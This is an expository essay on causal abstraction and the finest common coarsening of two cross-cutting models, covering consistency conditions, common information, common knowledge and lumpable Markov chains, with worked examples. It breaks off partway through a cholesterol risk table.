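# Common coarsenings of two cross-cutting causal models and what they discard

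## Causal models, coarser versions of them, and models that cut across each other

A causal model lists the variables of a system and states how each one depends on the others, so that a user can work out what would happen if one of them were changed. Most systems can be modelled in many ways. A model of an election can include all 99 ballots, the number of yes votes in each of a few groups of voters, or only the result. The model of group totals is a coarser version of the model of ballots, because the totals can be computed from the ballots but not the reverse. Two coarse models can also cut across each other, meaning that each keeps information the other discards. This happens when a pollster adds up ballots by age and an organiser adds them up by district. A common coarsening of their two models is a third model that can be computed from either one alone. The theory of causal abstraction,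 most of it written since 2017, defines these relations precisely.

### Models and interventions

The usual formalism is the structural causal model (SCM), which goes back to Judea Pearl. In *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions*, Schooltink and Zennaro (2024) define an SCM by four parts: exogenous variables, which act as noise and get their values from outside the model; endogenous variables, which the model explains; a function for each endogenous variable that computes its value from its direct causes and its noise; and a probability distribution over the noise. A state of the model assigns a value to every endogenous variable.

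Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, give a small example, a room with a window and two light bulbs. The variables B₁ and B₂ equal 1 when the corresponding bulb is on, and L equals 1 when there is light in the room. The equations are

B₁ = E₁, B₂ = E₂, L = OR(B₁, B₂, E₃),

where the three noise terms are independent fair coin flips and E₃ can stand for daylight. Left alone, the room is light with probability 7/8.

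An intervention do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged. Removing the first bulb, do(B₁ = 0), lowers the probability of light to 3/4, and removing both bulbs lowers it to 1/2. Intervening is different from observing. Someone who observes a dark room can infer that both bulbs are off, but someone who makes it dark by other means, do(L = 0), learns nothing about the bulbs, and each is still on with probability 1/2. Rubenstein and colleagues also attach to every model a list of permitted interventions, roughly those that somebody could carry out. For the room, they list removing either bulb, both or neither.

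### The consistency equation

Suppose now that there is a fine model and a coarse model of the same system. An abstraction map τ assigns a coarse state to each fine state. It thereby turns any distribution over fine states into a distribution over coarse ones (the "pushforward"): the probability of a coarse state is the total probability of the fine states that τ sends to it. A companion map ω pairs permitted interventions on the fine model with interventions on the coarse model. Write Pᵢ for the distribution over fine states after intervention i, and Qⱼ for the distribution over coarse states after intervention j. The two models are consistent if

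τ(Pᵢ) = Qⱼ, where j = ω(i), for every permitted i.

In words, intervening and then coarsening gives the same distribution as coarsening and then intervening.

The light bulb example shows how this can hold and how it can fail. Merge the two bulbs into one variable K, equal to 1 when at least one of them is on, and let the coarse equation be L = OR(K, E₃), with K on three quarters of the time. Removing both bulbs corresponds to do(K = 0), and the room is then light with probability 1/2 in both models. Removing only the first bulb has no counterpart in the coarse model, because it leaves K on with probability 1/2, while every coarse intervention either leaves that probability at 3/4 or fixes K at 0 or 1. The merged model is therefore usable only by someone who can't remove one bulb without the other.

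Rubenstein and colleagues motivate their work with a more serious failure, from medicine. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but it is the sum of a harmful kind (LDL) and a protective kind (HDL). Two diets can raise the sum equally while pushing the risk in opposite directions, so experiments on the effect of total cholesterol gave contradictory results. Total cholesterol is a well-defined function of the fine state, but it does not support a causal model of heart disease.

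### Five definitions, each stricter than the last

*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) starts from Rubenstein and colleagues' definition of when τ and ω make one model a coarser version of another, and tightens it four times. In the paper's main example, 99 people vote for or against a proposition, and the campaign can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. The fine model has a variable for each ballot, each advertisement and the total. The coarse model sorts the voters into three groups of 33 (older and wealthier voters, soccer moms, young singles), keeps the number of yes votes in each group, and replaces the total with a yes-or-no variable for whether the proposition passed. Within each group, 2³³ voting patterns, about 8.6 billion, reduce to 34 possible totals.

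The starting point is **exact transformation**, which requires that the consistency equation hold and that ω reach every permitted coarse intervention and preserve order. Preserving order means that if one intervention sets everything another sets and more, their counterparts must stand in the same relation. Rubenstein and colleagues show why this matters with two variables that always sum to 0 without any intervention. Without the order condition, ω may pair "do nothing" in the fine model with "set the sum to 0" in the coarse one. The voting model passes if the only permitted interventions are on the advertisements. Interventions on single ballots must be excluded because it is unclear what making voter 3 vote yes should mean for a model that has only group totals.

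Beckers and Halpern show that this definition is too permissive, because two unrelated models can be exact transformations of each other. In their example, the only intervention allowed in either model is doing nothing, and each model puts all the probability on one setting of its noise, so only one state actually occurs. The map in each direction sends every state of one model to the state that occurs in the other.

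**Uniform transformation** rules out matches that depend on a lucky choice of probabilities. It requires that, for every distribution over the fine model's noise, some distribution over the coarse model's noise makes the equation hold. Beckers and Halpern prove that, when ω is order-preserving and surjective, this is equivalent to having a map from fine noise settings to coarse ones under which the two models agree case by case. The voting model also meets this requirement, but the unrelated pair does not.

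There is still too much freedom in choosing the maps. Suppose X₂ copies X₁ in one model and the two variables are independent in another. If the only permitted interventions set X₁ in the first model and set both variables to a common value in the second, then each model is a uniform transformation of the other, although only the first has a causal link between X₁ and X₂. The "coarse" model can also be the more detailed one. Beckers and Halpern construct such a model by adding a switch to the original. Their τ maps every state to one in which the switch is on, and the equations can do anything when it is off.

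**Abstraction** deals with both problems. The map τ must be surjective, so every coarse state comes from some fine state, and τ now determines ω. A coarse intervention is the counterpart of a fine one if applying τ to all the fine states that agree with the fine intervention gives exactly the set of coarse states that agree with the coarse intervention. If no coarse intervention meets this condition, the fine one has no counterpart. Fixing all 33 ballots in a group, with 20 of them yes, corresponds to setting the group's total to 20. Fixing only one ballot to yes has no counterpart, because it rules out a total of 0 and nothing else, which no coarse intervention does. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) treat surjectivity as essential to any abstraction relation, causal or not.

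**Strong abstraction** removes the modeller's discretion over the list of interventions. Every intervention on the coarse model must have a fine counterpart, and consistency must hold for every fine intervention to which the rule above assigns a partner. Two cases that pass the previous test fail here:

- On a grid of 100 by 100 black or white pixels, let the coarse variables be the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The halves overlap. If 4,000 pixels in the upper half are black, at least 1,500 of those lie on the left, so nobody can set one count and leave the other free.
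- For an object with a mass, a height and a velocity, let the coarse variables be its kinetic and potential energy. Fixing a positive mass still leaves every pair of energies possible, so the rule pairs it with doing nothing. But changing the mass does change both energies.

**Constructive abstraction** also requires the fine variables to fall into separate clusters, one for each coarse variable, with perhaps a leftover cluster that the coarse model ignores. Each coarse variable depends only on its own cluster. This excludes cases where one fine variable feeds two coarse ones, as mass feeds both energies. The voting model qualifies once the list of interventions is long enough, as Lorenz and Tull verify. In their version, the coarse noise for a group retains the noise of all 33 members, so the members can respond differently to the advertisements. Beckers and Halpern expected constructive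 abstraction to be the most common kind in practice. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) gives this some support, since it starts from disjoint groups of variables, with a dummy group for the unused ones. Schooltink and Zennaro connect constructive abstraction with clustering the nodes of a causal graph.

Whether the last step excludes anything of substance is an open question. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that every strong abstraction is constructive, given a few minor technical conditions. In the essay *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, John Wentworth thought this was probably false and gave the example of a fluid, which one can describe particle by particle or by densities at each point in space. He later withdrew the example because its map was not an abstraction in the required sense, and proposed another in which one variable in the finer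 model encodes how the others are scrambled. Lorenz and Tull still treat the conjecture as open. They also report that the field has no consensus on which definition suits which situation, so anyone claiming that one model is "coarser" than another needs to specify the definition.

### Coarser as an order

All five definitions use a map from fine states to coarse states. This map sorts the fine states into blocks, one for each coarse state it reaches. In the voting model, two voting patterns belong to the same block when they agree on the advertisements, the three group totals and the winner. The blocks do not overlap and together they cover all the fine states, so they form a partition. Renaming the coarse states does not change the partition.

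One partition refines another when each of its blocks lies inside a block of the other. Suppose surjective maps τ_A and τ_B take the states of the same fine model to the states of models A and B. Then A's partition refines B's exactly when B's state is a function of A's state, that is, when τ_B = g ∘ τ_A for some map g. Adding up three group totals is an example of such a g. Refinement is a partial order because every partition refines itself, two partitions that refine each other are equal, and a refinement of a refinement is a refinement. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that exact transformations compose, and Beckers and Halpern prove the same for uniform ones, so in both cases coarsening a consistent coarsening again gives a consistent one.

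However, the order on partitions leaves out the equations. Total cholesterol induces a partition, as any function does, and problems arise only when someone intervenes. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) likewise accepts any surjective map as an abstraction and treats consistency as a separate property that the map may lack.

### Cross-cutting models

If A refines B, then B is the most detailed coarser version that the two models share. B is a coarser version of A and, trivially, of itself, and no shared version can be more detailed because it must be computable from B. For example, A might give the total for each group while B gives only the overall total.

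A and B are cross-cutting when neither refines the other, meaning that A merges some pair of fine states that B separates, and B merges another pair that A separates. For example, A could record the 99 voters' yes votes by social group and B could record them by district, where each of the three districts has eleven members of each of the three groups. If a yes voter and a no voter from the same group but different districts exchange ballots, B's totals change and A's do not. If the two voters are instead from the same district but different groups, A's totals change and B's do not.

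Summing either A's totals or B's gives the overall number of yes votes, whatever the ballots were, so the two models share a coarsening. In general, a shared coarsening of A and B consists of a coarse model and two maps, f from A and g from B, with f(τ_A(s)) = g(τ_B(s)) for every fine state s. The one-state model always qualifies, since f and g can send everything to its single state, but it is useless because it discards all information about s.

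Sometimes the only common coarsening of two models is the trivial one, which treats all values alike. Massidda, Geiger and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions*, coarsen a model that multiplies two integers by keeping only whether each number is even. Multiplication becomes OR, because a product is even when at least one factor is. One could instead keep only each number's remainder on division by three, because the remainder of a product depends only on the remainders of its factors. Both coarse models are causally sound, and they cross-cut because 1 and 3 agree in parity but differ in remainder, while 1 and 4 do the reverse. A common coarsening would have to treat n and n + 2 alike, because the parity model merges them, and n and n + 3 alike, because the remainder model does. It would therefore treat n + 2 and n + 3 alike, and so every integer and its successor,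 which leaves no distinction between any integers.

The first question about a cross-cutting pair is whether it has any shared coarsening beyond the trivial one, and whether that coarsening still obeys the consistency equation. If there are several, as with the number of yes votes and the name of the winning side, the next question is whether one is the most detailed, so that all the others follow from it, and how to construct it (category theorists would look for a pushout). The last question is which of A's distinctions every shared coarsening with B must erase. This matters if what people value is stated in the concepts of A. For example, the pollster may care whether older voters backed the proposition, and you can't tell that from the overall count.

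## The finest partition of states that two models share

Whether two models have a nontrivial common coarsening depends first on how they sort the fine states, and one can settle that without looking at their causal equations. Only the maps τ_A and τ_B from the fine states to the two models matter. Take a lake with six fine states, where A describes how the water looks and B describes its nutrients:

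| Fine state | State of A | State of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | clear | low |
| 2 | clear | medium |
| 3 | murky | medium |
| 4 | murky | high |
| 5 | frozen | ice |
| 6 | frozen | ice |

The two models cross-cut. A merges states 1 and 2, which B separates, and B merges 2 and 3, which A separates.

### The compatibility graph

The compatibility graph has a dot for each state of A and each state of B, with an edge between two dots when some fine state falls under both. For the lake, states 1 to 4 give the path low – clear – medium – murky – high, and states 5 and 6 both give the edge frozen – ice. No edge connects the path to frozen or ice, so the graph has two connected components (a component is a dot together with every dot reachable from it along edges).

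The components are the states of the finest common coarsening. The two maps of a shared coarsening must satisfy f(τ_A(s)) = g(τ_B(s)) for every fine state s. Every edge comes from some s, so f and g must give its two ends the same coarse state. State 1 groups low with clear, state 2 groups clear with medium, and so on along the path. No shared coarsening can therefore separate two dots in the same component. Conversely, giving every dot the name of its component satisfies the equation, so the components form a shared coarsening. The lake models share only the distinction between open water and ice.

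Two models can both separate a pair of states that any shared model must merge. Here, both models separate state 1, which is clear and low in nutrients, from state 4, which is murky and high in nutrients. But the chain through states 2 and 3 forces any shared model to merge states 1 and 4.

The same graph appears in cryptography, where *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) defines the common part of two random variables as the label of the component that contains their values. *Parameterized Complexity of Vehicle Routing* (2025) gives an example with almost the same pair of partitions as the lake's, except that 5 and 6 are separate in the second partition. The resulting blocks are also {1,2,3,4} and {5,6}.

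*Combining Determinism and Indeterminism* (2020) proves that when the fine states lie in a row and every block is an unbroken interval, the blocks of the finest common coarsening are maximal chains of overlapping intervals. A boundary therefore survives exactly when both models have it. Model A has boundaries after states 2 and 4, and model B has them after 1, 3 and 4, so only the boundary after 4 remains.

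The graph also shows that the pollster's group totals and the organiser's district totals share nothing finer than the overall number of yes votes, although each model has 34³ = 39,304 states. For any three group totals that add up to T, we can assign the yes votes to the three districts in rotation, one group at a time, with each group continuing the rotation where the last one stopped. No district receives more than eleven yes votes from any group, so some pattern of ballots matches this assignment. The resulting district totals depend only on T. Every state of the pollster's model with total T therefore has an edge to the same state of the organiser's model, and the graph has exactly 100 components, one for each total from 0 to 99.

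### Computing the components

For models small enough to list, the standard method is union-find. It starts with every state of A and every state of B in its own group. For each fine state s, it merges the group containing τ_A(s) with the group containing τ_B(s) if they differ. The groups left at the end are the components.

The lake example starts with seven groups. State 1 merges clear with low, and states 2, 3 and 4 add medium, murky and high to that group in turn, which leaves three groups. State 5 merges frozen with ice, which leaves two, and state 6 changes nothing.

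The computer stores each group as a tree, with pointers leading from every member to a representative at the root. It finds a member's group by following the pointers to the root, and merges two groups by pointing one root at the other. If it always attaches the smaller tree to the larger and redirects each pointer it follows straight to the root, the running time is almost proportional to the number of fine states.

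*On the computational tractability of a geographic clustering problem arising in redistricting* (2020) gives a version that needs no graph. It starts with one partition and repeatedly merges blocks that intersect the same block of the other. In the lake example, {1,2} and {3,4} both intersect B's block {2,3}, so they merge, while {5,6} stays unchanged. Neither version would help with the ballots, because nobody can go through 2⁹⁹ patterns one at a time. The ballots need an argument like the one for the card deal.

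### The pushout of sets

Category theorists describe the same construction by what it does for every other shared coarsening. Let S be the set of fine states. A pushout of τ_A and τ_B is a set C with maps p_A from A and p_B from B such that

1. p_A(τ_A(s)) = p_B(τ_B(s)) for every s in S, and
2. for any other set D with maps f and g that satisfy the same equation, there is exactly one map h from C to D with f = h ∘ p_A and g = h ∘ p_B.

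The first condition makes C a shared coarsening, and the second makes every other shared coarsening a coarser version of C.

To prove that the components form a pushout, let C be the set of components and let p_A and p_B send each state to its component. The two ends of an edge lie in the same component, so condition 1 holds. For condition 2, take any D, f and g. By the argument about edges, f and g take a single common value on each component, so let h send the component to that value. Then f = h ∘ p_A and g = h ∘ p_B. This h is unique because every component contains a state of A, and the value of f at that state determines the value of h on the component.

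The pushout is also unique up to renaming. If C and C′ are both pushouts, condition 2 gives a map from each to the other. Composing these maps in either order must give the identity map, because the identity meets the requirements of condition 2 and only one map can.

One can also build C directly from the fine states. *Interleaving by Parts* (2019) takes the smallest equivalence relation that contains both partitions' relations, and calls the resulting set of classes their finest common coarsening. For the lake, two fine states are equivalent if they agree in A or in B, or if they are linked by a chain of states in which each neighboring pair agrees in A or in B.

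The most detailed shared coarsening of two partitions always exists, but this depends on requiring exact agreement. Chernov, Muchnik and colleagues prove in *Upper semi-lattice of binary strings* that a greatest shared part can fail to exist once "computable from" allows a small amount of extra information.

### Join or meet

Some authors call this partition the join of the two partitions and others call it the meet, depending on how they order partitions. In an ordered collection, the join of two elements is the lowest element above both, and the meet is the highest element below both. Combinatorialists usually put finer partitions lower, so the finest common coarsening lies above the two partitions and is their join. *Interleaving by Parts* and the thesis *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) use "join" in this sense.

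Information theorists and game theorists usually rank finer partitions higher because they are more informative. This reverses the order, so the finest common coarsening becomes the meet. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, defines "join" in footnotes as the coarsest common refinement and "meet" as the finest common coarsening. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, also use the term "meet".

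Papers that swap the words "join" and "meet" also swap the symbols ∨ and ∧. Depending on the paper, A ∨ B is either the least detailed model from which one can compute both A and B, or the most detailed model that one can compute from either alone. The phrase "finest common coarsening" means the same thing under both conventions.

### Common information

Péter Gács and János Körner arrived at this construction in 1973 while working on communication. Two people observe different random variables, X and Y, and must produce the same output without talking to each other. *Gács-Körner Common Information*, a documentation page for the Python package dit, presents this as a game in which isolated players try to write down the same symbol. They also try to make the symbol as informative as possible, since they could always match by writing one fixed symbol that carried no information about what they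 observed.

The measure of informativeness is entropy, H(W) = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w), in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit, and a constant has none. The Gács–Körner common information of X and Y is

K(X; Y) = max H(W), subject to W = f(X) = g(Y),

where f and g can be any functions. If X is the state of A and Y the state of B, the constraint is the definition of a shared coarsening. The best W is the component label, because every other candidate is a function of it and so has no more entropy. Gács and Körner originally let the two people observe long sequences and disagree with a vanishing probability, and proved that this gains nothing: the maximum rate is still the entropy of the component label.

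Mutual information is a different quantity. It measures how much one learns about one variable from seeing the other, I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y). With all six states of the lake equally likely:

- A has three equally likely states and an entropy of log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. B has 1.918 bits, and the pair has 2.252.
- The mutual information is therefore 1.585 + 1.918 − 2.252 = 1.252 bits (before rounding the terms).
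- The shared label is "open water" with probability 2/3 and "ice" with probability 1/3, which gives 0.918 bits.

Banerjee and Griffith (2015), in *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information*, write mutual information as the entropy of the common part plus the mutual information that remains once the common part is known. For the lake, the remainder is 1/3 of a bit, because clarity is still evidence about nutrients in open water, where clear water rules out a high nutrient level. But nobody can turn that evidence into a label on which the two models always agree.

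The remainder can be all of the mutual information. Take 16 equally likely fine states in a row, let A pair them as {1,2}, {3,4}, …, {15,16}, and let B shift the pairs by one place, as {1}, {2,3}, …, {14,15}, {16}. The two partitions have no boundary in common, and the compatibility graph is a single path through all 17 dots, so the models share only the trivial coarsening. But A has 3 bits of entropy, B has 3.125 and the pair has 4, so the mutual information is 2.125 bits. Knowing the state of A always narrows B down to two neighbouring states. With 2m fine states, the mutual information is log₂ m − 1 + 1/m bits, so adding fine states raises it without limit while the common information stays at zero.

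The common part depends only on which pairs of states can occur together. How often they occur affects the number of bits but not the partition. Ahlswede and Körner (2006), in *On Common Information and Related Characteristics of Correlated Information Sources*, written in 1974, acknowledge that this can seem unsatisfactory. In the lake example, if state 3 never occurred, murky water would always mean high nutrients, and one could compute all of A from B. But any positive probability for state 3 removes the distinction between clear and murky from the shared model. *Intersection Information Based on Common Randomness* describes the same discontinuity when a little noise disturbs a perfect correlation.

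When each model is split into its shared part and a private remainder, only the shared part is unique. For example, recovering A from the distinction between open water and ice requires a further variable that separates clear from murky. That variable can group frozen with either clear or murky, and there is no reason to prefer one grouping over the other. Banerjee and Griffith give another example with six states and credit the general point to Hexner and Ho.

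With three models, the shared part also behaves differently from an intersection of sets. Suppose A records one fair coin flip, B records another, and a third model records whether the two flips match. The third model shares nothing with A or with B, but it is a coarsening of A and B combined. Banerjee and Griffith use this case to show that the lattice of partitions isn't distributive. So one can't find what a model shares with a combination of others by comparing it with each separately.

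### Common knowledge

Three years after Gács and Körner, Robert Aumann used the same partition to define common knowledge. An event is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Suppose one person sees only the state of A and the other only the state of B. Aumann defines an event as common knowledge at a fine state s if the event includes the whole block containing s in the finest common coarsening.

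The proof that this matches the informal idea of common knowledge uses the compatibility graph. The first person knows an event if it contains her block. She knows that the second person knows it if the event contains every block of his that overlaps hers. Each further "knows that" requires the event to contain another layer of overlapping blocks, until the layers fill the component.

If the lake is in state 1, the woman who sees clear water and the man who sees low nutrients both know that nutrients are not high. She also knows that he knows, since he must be seeing either low or medium. But she can't be sure that he knows that she knows. If the state were 2, he would see medium and have to allow for state 3, in which she would see murky water and could not rule out a high level. But it is common knowledge that the lake is open water.

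The difference can be hard to detect when the chain is long. In the 16-state staircase, if the true state is 1 and the event is "the state is not 16", statements about the event of the form "she knows that he knows that she knows …" are true up to fourteen levels deep and false at the fifteenth.

Aumann's theorem is that two people with the same prior probabilities must assign equal probabilities to an event if their current probabilities for it are common knowledge. The proof takes one block of the finest common coarsening of their partitions. The first person's partition divides that block into pieces, and she assigns the event the same probability q₁ in every piece, so the event's probability in the whole block is also q₁. By the same reasoning, that probability equals q₂, the probability the second person assigns in each of his pieces, so q₁ and q₂ must be equal.

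Two people can know each other's probabilities for an event and still disagree. Aumann's counterexample has four equally likely states, which one person partitions as {α,β}, {γ,δ} and the other as {α,β,γ}, {δ}. The event is {α,δ} and the true state is α. The first person gives the event probability 1/2, the second gives it 1/3, and each knows the other's figure. The cells of their partitions overlap in a chain that links all four states, so they share only the trivial coarsening and need not agree.

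Banerjee and Griffith count at least four independent early appearances of this partition: a short note by Claude Shannon, the work of Gács and Körner, Aumann's paper, and work by Hexner and Ho.

### Random partitions

Pittel (2000), in *Where the Typical Set Partitions Meet and Join*, considers two partitions of n states, drawn independently with every partition equally likely. The probability that their only common coarsening is the one-block partition is 1 − O(log³n / n), which tends to 1 as n grows. It is below 1 for every n above 1, because both draws can produce the same partition with more than one block.

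The fraction of pairs that share nothing approaches 1 slowly at first. Canfield counts these pairs exactly for small n in *Meet and Join within the Lattice of Set Partitions* (2001). Dividing his counts by the total number of pairs gives 60 percent for three states, 48 percent for seven, and 50 percent for ten (6,746,244,739 of about 13.5 billion pairs). His sharper formula for large n gives about 97 percent for a thousand states.

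The formula begins 1 − r²/n, where r solves reʳ = n and grows roughly like log n. In a random partition, a given state has a block to itself with probability of about r/n, so both partitions isolate it with probability of about r²/n². Summing over the n states gives the correction r²/n. When two large random partitions do have a nontrivial common coarsening, it usually just separates one fine state, which both partitions isolate, from all the others.

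We can infer little from this result about models that people build, and Pittel shows that it depends heavily on how the partitions are drawn. If one forms each partition by giving every state one of n labels at random, the probability that the two partitions share only the trivial coarsening tends to 0. He leaves the proof to the reader, but a rough count makes this plausible. A given state has a probability of about 1/e of being the only one with its label, so about 1/e², or 13.5 percent, of all states are alone in their blocks in both partitions.

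Modellers define blocks by variables and thresholds, which neither method does. Two people who study the same system often choose the same variables and thresholds for the same reason. Both lake models separate ice from open water because freezing changes nearly everything about a lake. The pollster and the organiser share 100 totals because both add up the same ballots, whereas two partitions of 2⁹⁹ ballot patterns drawn as in Pittel's theorem would almost certainly share no distinctions. The theorem shows that two detailed models of one system need not share any. Finding out whether a particular pair does requires computing the components.

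### Why the models need a common reference

Everything so far assumes that we know which state of A and which state of B describe the same fine state. Without that knowledge, the equation f(τ_A(s)) = g(τ_B(s)) does not constrain f and g, and any way of matching labels looks like a shared coarsening. For coarse models with two states, there are 42 ways to sort A's three labels and B's four into two matched groups, and 41 of them are spurious for the lake. One could also match all three of A's labels separately, say clear with high, murky with ice, and frozen with low and medium. This would make A look like a coarser version of B, but it would equate murky water with ice.

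Karakasis and Saad describe a practical case in which two perception systems from different manufacturers watch a road intersection and label each object they detect, each using its own set of labels. A third system receives only the labels and has to translate them into a common set. It learns the translation from the pairs of labels that the two systems give to the same object. In their example, the finest common labelling is light vehicle, heavy vehicle and person. The objects correspond to the fine states. One system uses "car" for objects that the other labels "sedan" or "SUV", so all three labels belong together.

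The opposite error is to treat every combination of labels as possible. Each state of A is then compatible with each state of B, so the graph has one component and the models appear to share nothing. The dit documentation warns that unless users specify which joint outcomes can occur, the software can take all combinations of the labels and return a trivial common part.

Before the first observation, the graph has no edges and nothing limits the matching. Each observed pair of labels adds an edge or confirms an existing one, so if the labels are correct, more data can only merge components. An estimate from too few observations therefore errs by overstating how much the models agree. Someone who has seen the lake in every state except 3 would conclude that both models separate clear water from murky, but a single observation of state 3, murky water with medium nutrients, would show that they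 don't.

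## When the shared partition respects interventions

The components of the compatibility graph give a coarser version of both A and B, but, as with total cholesterol, a partition alone doesn't support causal claims. For one cause and one effect, if A and B each correctly predict what interventions do, then the model they share does too, and the proof takes a few lines.

### Consistent pairs of partitions

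Let X be a cause that someone can set and Y an effect. The response table lists P(y | do(x)), the probability of each effect y after setting X to x. A coarse model sorts the values of X into cause blocks and the values of Y into effect blocks. It is consistent if merged causes have the same coarse effects, that is, if

P(Y ∈ E | do(x)) = P(Y ∈ E | do(x′)) for every effect block E

whenever x and x′ are in the same cause block. Users of the coarse model can then choose a cause block without caring which of its members they get. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2015), in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, apply this test to coarser descriptions of a cause and its effect.

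Merging effects never breaks consistency, because the probability of a merged block is a sum of probabilities that already agreed. Splitting causes never breaks it either, because fewer equalities remain to check. Merging causes or splitting effects can break it.

Suppose the lake from the previous section has an upstream sluice gate with four settings, and its autumn setting affects the lake's state in January. The entries are percentages.

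| Setting | 1: clear, low | 2: clear, medium | 3: murky, medium | 4: murky, high | 5 or 6: ice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| b | 30 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| c | 30 | 5 | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| d | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 60 |

Model A, which describes how the water looks, can merge settings a and b because both give a 50 percent chance of clear water, 30 percent of murky water and 20 percent of ice. It can't merge setting c with them, because c gives clear water only 35 percent of the time. Model B, which describes nutrients, can merge settings b and c because both give a 30 percent chance of low nutrients, 30 percent of medium, 20 percent of high and 20 percent of ice. It has to keep setting a separate, because that setting gives low nutrients only 10 percent of the time.

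### Why the finest common coarsening is consistent

We can build the finest common coarsening separately for causes and for effects. If every combination can occur, as here, this gives the same result as building it for cause-effect pairs. The lake models share the cause blocks {a, b, c} and {d} and the effect blocks "open water" and "ice". Settings a, b and c each freeze the lake with probability 20 percent, and d with probability 60 percent, so the shared model is consistent. A and B each predict different outcomes for a and c, but these differ only within the open water block.

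The general proof follows the same chain. Let A and B be consistent, and let E be a shared effect block.

1. E is a union of A's effect blocks. If A merges x and x′, each of those blocks is as likely after do(x) as after do(x′). Adding up the probabilities gives the same equality for E.
2. E is also a union of B's effect blocks, so the equality holds for any two causes that B merges.
3. If x and x′ are in the same shared cause block, a chain of causes connects them, in which A or B merges each neighbouring pair. The probability of E stays the same at every link, so it is the same at both ends.

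The argument works for any number of models. It does need exact equality, because small errors can add up along a chain.

By the contrapositive of this result, if the probability of a shared effect differs between do(x) and do(x′), then x and x′ can't be in the same shared cause block, so both models must distinguish them. Both lake models separate ice from open water, and the chance of ice under setting d differs from that under the other settings. So we know, without looking at how either model sorts the settings, that both must separate d from the others.

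The proof also works under a weaker assumption, that the causes A merges agree on the shared effects. The model A and B share can therefore be correct even when both of them are faulty. For example, if A wrongly merged a with c, it would mispredict how often the water is clear, but the shared model would still be correct about ice.

### Lumpable Markov chains

Probabilists have studied this condition, called lumpability, since 1963. A Markov chain moves at random between states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. John Kemeny and Laurie Snell asked when one can merge states and still have a Markov chain. Grimmett and Holmes (2025) state their answer in *Coalescence in Markov Chains*: for any blocks R and S, the total probability of moving into S must be the same from every state in R. This is the consistency condition with the current state as the cause, the next state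 as the effect, and a single partition for both.

*Information-Theoretic Reduction of Markov Chains* (Geiger, 2022) calls this version "strong" to distinguish it from weak and exact lumpability. The strong version suits interventions because it must hold whatever state an intervention puts the chain in. Weak lumpability requires only that the merged process be a Markov chain for some starting distribution.

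D'Angeli and Donno (2013) point out in *The Lumpability Property for a Family of Markov Chains on Poset Block Structures* that one chain can have several lumpings, none of which refines another. In their four-state example, states 0 and 1 each lead to 0 or 1 with probability 5/12 apiece and to 2 or 3 with probability 1/12 apiece. For states 2 and 3, these probabilities are swapped. They lump the chain into {0, 2} and {1, 3}, and it is equally likely to stay in either block or leave it. One can also lump the chain into {0, 1} and {2, 3}, and it then stays in its current block with probability 5/6. The two lumpings cross-cut, and their only common coarsening is the trivial one.

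D'Angeli and Donno prove that a lumping of a lumped chain is a lumping of the original chain. The proof above carries over to cross-cutting lumpings, but another of their results gives a shorter proof that the finest common coarsening of two lumpings is itself a lumping. For any function f of the state, let Pf be the function whose value at each state is the expected value of f one step later. A partition is a lumping exactly when Pf is constant on every block whenever f is. If f is constant on the blocks of the finest common coarsening, then it is constant on the blocks of each lumping, so Pf is too. Pf is therefore constant on the blocks of the finest common coarsening, because any two states in such a block are linked by a sequence of states in which each consecutive pair shares a block of one of the lumpings.

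Consistency is rare in random tables. Grimmett and Holmes draw every entry of a transition table uniformly at random and rescale each row to sum to 1. For any block that contains at least two states but not all of them, the probabilities of moving into it from two different states are independent continuous random variables, so they are equal with probability zero. Almost no random chain therefore has a nontrivial lumping. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt reach a similar conclusion about coarser pairs of causes and effects.

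When a coarse model is consistent, the reason is often symmetry. The group totals in the voting model work because the members of a group respond alike to the advertisements, so swapping two of them changes no probability. Symmetry isn't the only possible reason, though. D'Angeli and Donno show that all lumpings of a random walk on the leaves of a rooted tree come from symmetries, but that some lumpings of a more general version, where the underlying order is not a single chain, do not.

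### Combining two consistent models

The finest common coarsening keeps what both models record, while the coarsest common refinement keeps what either records and can be inconsistent even if both models are consistent.

Let x be a bit that someone can set, let Y₁ be a fair coin flip, and let Y₂ = Y₁ xor x. Model A records only Y₁, and Model B records only Y₂. Both are consistent, because each bit is a fair coin flip whatever the value of x. Their common refinement records both bits but still omits x. After do(x = 0) the two bits always match, and after do(x = 1) they never do. The common refinement puts these two interventions in one block, so no single prediction about whether the bits will match is correct for both.

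This construction is the one-time pad from cryptography, where x is the message, Y₁ the key and Y₂ the ciphertext. Neither the key nor the ciphertext alone gives any information about the message, but together they determine it.

The functions from the Markov chain proof show where the argument fails. The expected value of any function of Y₁ plus any function of Y₂ doesn't depend on x. But the common refinement also allows functions that combine the bits in other ways, such as the one that equals 1 when they match, and the consistency of A and B doesn't determine whether the expected values of those functions depend on x.

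Closure under common coarsening makes it possible to repair an inconsistent model by adding as little detail as possible. At least one consistent model refines the inconsistent one, namely the fine model itself. The finest common coarsening of any two such refinements is also consistent and still refines the original, so exactly one of them is coarser than all the others. For any distinction someone wants to keep, there is therefore a least detailed consistent model that keeps it.

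With one cause and one effect, one can repair the partition by keeping the effect blocks and splitting the cause blocks until all causes in a block give the same probabilities for the effect blocks. In the xor example, this means recording x again. In a Markov chain, splitting a cause block also splits an effect block, which can create new differences within blocks, so one has to repeat the step until nothing changes.

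### Coarsening a consistent model further

Only the finest common coarsening comes with a guarantee. A still coarser model, which A and B also share, may fail. Suppose that both models record LDL and HDL separately, and for illustration let each be either high or low, with the following risks of heart disease:

| | HDL low | HDL high |
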